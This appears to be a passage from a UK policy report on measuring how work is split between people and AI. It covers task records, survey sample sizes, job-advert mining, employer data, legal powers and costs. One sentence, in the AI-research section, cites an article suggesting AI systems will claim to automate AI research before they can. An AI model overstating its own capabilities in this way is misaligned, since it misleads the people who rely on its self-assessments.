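
The British review for the Skills and Productivity Board concluded that building a complete new taxonomy, with links to qualifications and regular updates, would be prohibitively expensive and slow. Interviews alone are a much less ambitious project, and Italy's experience suggests that a government could afford them but would find it harder to repeat them. The labour ministry financed the work that produced the 2007 survey, while the 2023 wave drew on EU project funds. This irregular funding may help to explain the ten-year gap. The 2022 tender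 also attracted only one bid, so INAPP would have had no obvious alternative if the contractor had dropped out.

Germany has the best record of maintaining its survey. BIBB has been involved in every round since 1979, although its partner changed from an employment research institute to BAuA. The rounds since 2006 are also largely comparable, according to van Berk and colleagues. Both institutes use the answers in their own research, which gives them a reason to keep paying for the survey and influences what they ask. The 2024 questionnaire has 17 items on work activities and 21 on health complaints. That balance makes sense for institutes concerned with training and safety, but 17 items give little detail about which tasks have passed to AI.

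The Australian classification lasted only about three years, even though a public body owned it. The European Commission is ESCO's permanent owner, but member states supply its data on qualifications, and by 2022 they had added very little. A pilot that used software to help match qualifications to skills gave unreliable results, and a feasibility study found that matching them by hand would cost more than it was worth.

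## How to build a dataset of human and AI work

Italy's experience suggests that a government can afford to survey workers about their tasks, but no national survey records who or what finished each one. A dataset that did would have to use amounts of completed work as its basic unit, instead of the average rating that O\*NET stores for each task in an occupation.

### What one record would contain

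Each record would cover one task, done in one way, at one workplace in one week. This example is for the invented lettings administrator, whose agency now uses AI to draft emails.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 6-digit code for whoever does the task, or used to do it | Lettings administrator |
| Task | Entry in the UK SSC's task library | Answer routine email enquiries |
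| Volume | Number of times completed | 40 |
| Time | Hours people spent on it, including checking | 1.7 |
| Who did it | One of four categories | AI, checked by a person |
| Quality | Share accepted without rework | 90% |
| Cost | Pay for those hours, plus AI charges | £22 |
| Date | Week in which the work took place | First week of March |

The administrator spends two minutes checking each email and six minutes rewriting each of the four that aren't good enough. At £12 an hour that comes to about £21, and the AI costs another £1.

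The four categories of who did the work need strict definitions:

- **Person alone:** nobody used AI for the task.
- **Person with AI:** a person produced the result and used AI for part of it.
- **AI checked by a person:** AI produced the whole result, and a person approved it before anyone used it.
- **AI alone:** the result went out without anybody looking at it.

If the administrator reads only one in 20 of the AI's emails, the other 19 belong under "AI alone", even if the agency describes its process as supervised. The record should also name the software, because people disagree about what counts as AI and may later want to sort the data differently.

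Volume is essential because a task that AI does alone takes up no human time. To add up different tasks, an analyst can weight each one by how long a person would need without AI:

share done by AI alone = Σ_k (d_k × a_k) / Σ_k (d_k × v_k)

Here v_k is the number of times task k was completed, a_k is the number of those times AI completed it alone, and d_k is the time a person needs to do the task without AI. The next table applies the formula to the administrator's old 40-hour week.

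| Task | Times a week | Hours needed without AI | Who does it now | Hours people spend now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write property descriptions | 5 | 4 | Person with AI | 2 |
| Answer routine email enquiries | 40 | 4 | AI checked by a person | 1.7 |
| Match rent payments to tenants' accounts | 2 | 8 | AI alone | 0 |
| Show people round properties | 15 | 12 | Person alone | 12 |
| Check properties for damage | 5 | 12 | Person alone | 12 |
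| Total | | 40 | | 27.7 |

AI alone does 8 of the 40 hours' worth of work (20%), and people working without AI do 60%. An analyst who had only the last column would conclude that people working without AI do 87% of the work and AI alone does none.

The most urgent data to collect is how long tasks take without AI. Once nearly every agency uses software to match payments, it will be hard to find anyone who knows how long the job takes by hand.

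Quality is the hardest field to fill in. The share of results that a person accepts is easy to record, but it depends on how carefully that person checks. For work that AI does alone, someone would have to inspect a random sample or count complaints.

### Work that disappears from worker surveys

A survey of workers can't provide all of this, because people report on the tasks they still do. Suppose 100 administrators all match rent payments, and 30 of them use AI for it. A year later, AI does the whole task for 40 of the administrators, 25 of whom used to do it with AI. Of the 60 who still match payments, five use AI. The survey would show AI use for the task falling from 30% to 8%, even though AI now does the task alone for 40 administrators and helps another five.

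Survey designers could reduce the problem by asking workers which tasks they stopped doing in the past year, and whether a colleague, a contractor, software or nobody does them now. This would catch many of the 40 cases, but it would still miss administrators who lost their jobs and new agencies that used software for the task from the start.

For those cases the information has to come from employers or AI providers. For example, an agency can count the payments its software matched, while the AI provider can count the requests it received but usually won't know whether the agency used the results. The employer's count is therefore better where both exist.

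### How many workers to ask

The size of the worker survey depends on whether its users want to know the level of AI use in an occupation or how much it has changed. For a level, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of workers who use AI for a task and n is the number asked. The table gives the margin when p is 30%, for surveys that cover all 412 British unit groups.

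| Workers per unit group | Workers in total | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12,360 | ±16 points |
| 71 | 29,252 | ±11 points |
| 100 | 41,200 | ±9 points |

The middle row matches O\*NET's average number of responses per occupation. All three margins assume that everyone in the group does the task. If only half do, a sample of 100 contains about 50 useful answers, and the margin rises to 13 points.

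Measuring change takes far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of d between two separate yearly samples, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each sample needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a 5-point change from 30%, this gives about 1,317 workers per unit group, or 543,000 a year across all groups. That is about three times the size of the Annual Population Survey, the largest existing source on occupations. Asking the same people each year would reduce the number needed, since their answers tend to be similar from year to year. If the correlation between years were 0.5, half as many people would be enough, but 271,000 is still unrealistic.

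Annual change is therefore measurable only for kinds of work that many occupations share. In the American survey by Bick and colleagues, respondents did an average of 4.7 of the listed activities. At that rate, 12,360 workers would give about 58,000 activity reports. That averages about 1,400 reports for each of O\*NET's 41 generalized work activities, just enough to detect a 5-point change. For the 332 intermediate activities, the average would be about 175 reports each, enough to detect only changes of about 14 points or more.

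These figures are slightly optimistic, because one person may report two tasks under the same activity and because weighting the answers makes them less precise. The pooling should be straightforward. The University of Warwick says the SSC's online explorer offers downloadable links to O\*NET's tasks and work activities.

A survey of 30 workers per unit group could then show each year how AI use had changed for broad activities. Every three years, analysts could combine the samples to get 90 workers per unit group and publish a three-year average for each occupation, with a margin of error of just over 9 percentage points. The survey could not detect a one-year jump in AI use in a single occupation, such as lettings administrators, unless the jump was very large.

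### What each source would add

No single source can fill in every field of the record.

| Source | What it adds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worker interviews | Tasks missing from the official list | Too few people to measure how common a task is |
| Survey module | Time and AI use for each task, by occupation | Relies on memory and misses tasks nobody does any more |
| Job adverts | Early signs of new tasks | Describe what employers want, not what workers do |
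| Employer records | Volumes, costs and work that AI does alone | Systems differ between firms, and small firms may keep few records |
| AI usage logs | Quick, detailed evidence of changing use | Usually lack the user's occupation and what happened to the output |
| Performance tests | Quality of work by people, by AI and by both together | Test tasks are tidier than real ones, and models may train on published tests |

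Interviews should come first, since a survey covers only the tasks on its list. The TaskNet interviews covered just six occupations and found dozens of tasks that O\*NET lacked. Between rounds of interviews, a blank space at the end of the survey would help catch missing tasks. O\*NET already uses one, and *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised process for turning workers' and experts' written suggestions into new tasks.

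The survey module would resemble the one Bick and colleagues used, but would also ask how many hours each task took last week. Asking respondents to make the hours add up to their working week would catch some bad estimates. Access Partnership's *Labor Data Readiness in the Age of AI* (2026), a consultancy's review of 21 countries, recommends adding tasks and AI use to labour force surveys. In the UK a separate survey would be safer, because ONS's main household survey has too few respondents and little room for new questions.

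### Using job adverts to find new tasks

Adverts appear every day and cost little to process. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, built free software that extracts tasks, skills, pay and other details from adverts, and ran it on more than 155 million American ones. To find tasks, it works in three steps:

1. A small language model decides whether each sentence describes a task.
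2. A second model compares the sentence with O\*NET's task statements and picks the one closest in meaning.
3. The software keeps the match if the similarity is above a threshold.

The researchers give the fullest test results for their skills tool, which works in the same way. They estimate that 86% of the matches it keeps are right, but that it finds only 58% of the skills in the adverts. If a set of adverts mentioned 1,000 skills, the tool would find 580 of them and add about 94 wrong matches. That may be good enough for following trends, as long as the tool keeps missing the same kinds of sentence.

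The third step makes new tasks hard to find. Suppose agencies start advertising for people to review an AI system's letters to tenants. If no existing task statement closely matches that work, the software will either discard the ad's sentence or attach it to an old task such as proofreading. A British version should save the sentences it can't match, group similar ones, and have people look at any group that is growing.

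Many of the saved sentences would be false alarms. The model that picks out skill sentences scored 98 out of 100 on data prepared in the same way as its training data, but between 69 and 77 when the researchers compared its decisions on other adverts with those of three large language models. Two human coders who reviewed a sample of disputed sentences agreed with each other about 75% of the time.

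British job adverts also need occupation codes. *Classifying vacancy data at 6-digit level SOC 2020* (Cárdenas-Rubio, 2021) used 2.4 million vacancies from three job sites, which had about 789,000 different job titles after cleaning. Coding software assigned 88.6% of the titles to a unit group. The rest are worth examining, because a new kind of job is more likely than an old one to have a title the software can't match.

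Computing power would not be an obstacle. Each of the American tools typically took 10 to 14 days to process the whole collection, mostly on a single graphics processor. At that speed, the 8 million British adverts behind the SSC would take less than a day.

Adverts should still be used only to suggest tasks to include in the survey. Meisenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that online adverts over-represent large firms and highly educated workers, and that one advert may stand for several vacancies or none. A task's absence from adverts is also weak evidence that AI has taken it over, since an employer may leave out a task that every applicant would expect.

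### Employer records, usage logs and tests

Employers' systems are the best source on how often each task is done. Property management software, for example, may record who or what completed each rent reconciliation, and the accounts show what the agency pays for AI. In June 2026 the UK government asked businesses for aggregated insights into how AI is changing roles, skills and employment, according to the law firm CMS (2026). A useful response would be more specific and give the number of times the firm completed each task in each of the four ways.

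Surveying workers and employers at the same workplaces would help statisticians catch misunderstandings before the survey goes national. If an agency says AI answers 80% of its emails but its administrators report writing most of them, one side has misunderstood the question, and statisticians can find out which.

AI providers could add early warnings. They should report traffic from business software separately from chats, because work that AI does alone is more likely to go through a company's own systems than a chat window.

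Performance tests would measure quality consistently, which none of the other sources can do. For a November 2026 report listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work from its own organisation. A national programme could similarly collect tasks from employers and test new models on them each year. It would have to keep most of the tasks secret and also test people working with AI.

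### A small example from AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) shows what a detailed task list for one field might look like. The closest O\*NET occupation to an AI researcher has 15 tasks, and the first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything a researcher does.

Epoch AI's list has more than 60 tasks in six categories, which follow the stages of a research project. One category, "Run", is divided into monitoring experiments in progress, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping public AI services reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times.

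The UK SSC could also use Epoch AI's rule. *The UK Standard Skills Classification* defines an occupational task as a job-related activity that typically requires one or more skills, which leaves open how large a task should be. Under Epoch AI's rule, checking a property for damage would become two tasks, inspecting it and writing the report.

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. The ratings correspond roughly to the four categories in the proposed record.

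| Epoch AI's rating | Role of AI | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | Person alone |
| 1 to 3 | Ranges from occasional convenience to doing large parts under close direction | Person with AI |
| 4 | Does most of the task while a person supervises and approves | AI checked by a person |
| 5 | Does the task with little or no human involvement | AI alone |

A single rating for each task can hide differences between teams. A task could be rated 3 because every team works closely with AI, or because half the teams barely use it and the other half have handed the task over to it. Counting completed work in each category would distinguish the two cases.

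The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they call quite subjective. They suggest improving the ratings by surveying AI researchers and sorting AI companies' internal usage logs by task. AI systems should not do the rating unaided. Epoch AI gave the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" to its October 2026 article on whether AI could automate AI research.

Another problem is that automation can remove the need for a task. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might share results in some other way. If they did, the number of memos in a dataset of completed work would fall to zero without AI having written any. The dataset would show that the task had disappeared but not why, so someone would have to ask the employer.

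People who know the field well compiled the list through a literature review and brainstorming, and they still expect to have missed tasks. Sixty tasks is about three times O\*NET's average for an occupation. Repeating the exercise for all 412 unit groups would be slow, so it makes sense to start with occupations in which AI use is already high.

### Keeping task codes comparable

Any change to the task list can look like a change in the work. The UK government's *Updating the UK Standard Skills Classification* (2026) says that the Office for National Statistics revises the structure of the occupational classification every ten years. It suggests that the Standard Skills Classification (SSC) may change significantly after one year and then be revised every five years. If both timetables hold, the SSC would change in 2027 and 2032 and the occupation codes in about 2030, causing three breaks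 in the data within six years. Moving the SSC's 2032 revision to 2030 would avoid one of them.

A few rules would limit the damage from the remaining breaks:

- Each task keeps its code permanently, and nobody reuses the code of a task that has gone.
- When staff split or merge tasks, they record which old codes the new ones came from.
- ONS keeps respondents' original wording, so that staff can recode it later.
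- For one year at each revision, staff code the same answers under both the old and new lists.

The last rule allows analysts to measure the effect of the revision. Suppose that in the same year, 30% of the work in an activity involves AI under the old list and 36% under the new one. The six-point difference comes from the change in codes, and analysts can remove it when they compare earlier and later years.

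### Confidentiality and the burden on respondents

O\*NET does not publish figures based on fewer than ten respondents, or estimates for regions or groups of people within an occupation. If a British dataset used the same threshold and ONS surveyed 100 workers in each unit group, the UK's 12 nations and regions would have about eight respondents each on average. Most regional figures for single occupations would then be imprecise and could not be published.

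Employers' figures need an additional rule because firms differ in size. If 12 agencies in a county report how many emails AI answers and one agency accounts for 90% of the total, its competitors could estimate its figure quite closely from the total. Statisticians therefore suppress totals that a few contributors dominate. Under one common rule, cited in O\*NET's documents, a total is sensitive if the five largest contributors supply more than 80% of it.

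AI providers should send counts for each task but keep the conversations private, since they may contain clients' names or medical details. This would make the providers' methods harder to check, so an auditor could run the same classification program on a small sample of conversations inside the company.

The time required of workers and employers looks manageable. A ten-minute questionnaire for 12,360 workers would take about 2,060 hours a year, compared with about 6,100 for O\*NET's workers and experts. If 4,000 employers each spent an hour on a return, that would add 4,000 hours, compared with 9,020 for O\*NET's employers. A firm that has to search several systems may need more than an hour, so employers should be able to send an export from their software instead of filling in a form.

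### Legal powers

ONS could use its existing legal powers. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947 requires the firms ONS selects to complete its business surveys. These surveys can ask for information that a firm has to work out, such as who does each task.

The other power, in section 45D of the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, covers existing records. The UK Statistics Authority, whose executive office is ONS, can send a business a written notice requiring information it holds. The notice can require data on several dates and in a particular format. It can also require the business to consult the authority before changing how it collects the data, which would help keep a long series consistent.

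The power has three limits. It covers only information that a business already holds, so a firm that doesn't record which emails AI answered has no such record to supply. It exempts small and micro businesses, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff, which include many lettings agencies. Section 45D also doesn't specify whether a notice covers data that an American AI company stores abroad, so the government would need legal advice before using the power to obtain usage logs.

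The UK Statistics Authority's *Statistics Statement of Principles and Code of Practice on changes to data systems* (2018) commits the authority to using compulsion only after every other reasonable approach has failed, including talks between senior staff. The authority must also consider alternative sources and keep the costs proportionate to the benefits. ONS would therefore have to ask AI providers and large employers to cooperate first, but the possibility of a notice gives it a stronger position than a purely voluntary agreement would.

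Tax records could show what happened to workers' pay and employment afterwards. *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments*, staff guidance from the tax authority, HMRC, confirms that the 2007 act permits HMRC to pass information to the statistics authority.

### Who would do what

Three public bodies already have most of the necessary roles.

| Body | Role in the dataset |
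|---|---|
| Skills England | Maintain the task list, review suggested new tasks and publish links between old and new codes |
| ONS | Maintain the occupation codes, run the worker and employer surveys, hold the raw data and publish the results |
| AI Economics Institute | Negotiate with AI providers, commission performance tests and analyse the results for government |

One reason to divide the work this way is that employers may trust ONS more than the institute. ONS promises businesses that it will treat their returns in strict confidence under the 2007 act. The institute belongs to two government departments, and an employer that has replaced staff with software may hesitate to say so to a body this close to ministers. If ONS holds the raw data and gives approved researchers secure access, the institute can still analyse the data.

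The AI Economics Institute's plans fit this arrangement fairly well. The institute intends to work with HMRC and ONS on what data could be available for research, and its prospectus lists new studies of AI's effects among its priorities. However, it would need ONS to run a survey that ONS has no budget for, and ONS would need Skills England to keep task codes stable for a dataset that Skills England doesn't publish. A written agreement on revision dates and funding would matter more than a new committee.

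### A staged plan and its cost

The costs below are estimates scaled from published programme costs. O\*NET budgets about $9.7 million a year for 8,118 individual respondents, or about $1,200 each, including finding people in rare occupations and analysing the results. Italy's fieldwork contract came to about €96 per interview, excluding the institute's own staff costs. At assumed exchange rates of $1.30 and €1.15 to the pound, the range is £84 to £920 per respondent. The estimates assume that an employer's return costs the same as a worker's response.

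| Stage | Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: pilot | 440 interviews, a survey of 2,000 workers and returns from 200 employers, in 20 unit groups | £0.2 million to £2.4 million |
| From year 2: national surveys | 12,360 workers and 4,000 employers each year | £1.4 million to £15 million a year |
| From year 3: performance tests | 30 tasks for each of 41 work activities | £0.7 million for the first model, then £0.2 million for each further model |

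The estimate for the tests assumes that professionals spend seven hours on each task, as in GDPval, and that three others each spend an hour comparing that work with AI's. It uses a rate of $70 an hour, close to what Mercor offered American lawyers and software developers. Testing people who work with AI would cost more.

The top of the range is unlikely because an online survey with a ten-minute questionnaire should cost much less per person than O\*NET's method, which starts with telephone calls to employers. The bottom is also unlikely because reaching 30 people in every unit group would be expensive for the rarest occupations. If the extra £23 million for the AI Economics Institute covered four years, it would provide £5.75 million a year. That could pay for the national surveys only if they cost well under half of the top estimate, and even then little would be left for the institute's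 other work.

The pilot should include occupations with high, moderate and low AI use, and at least a few in which employers say they have handed whole tasks to AI. It would mainly test whether employers can count the work that AI does alone. If most can't, a national survey would still measure how workers use AI, but ONS should delay the employer returns until firms' software can produce the figures.
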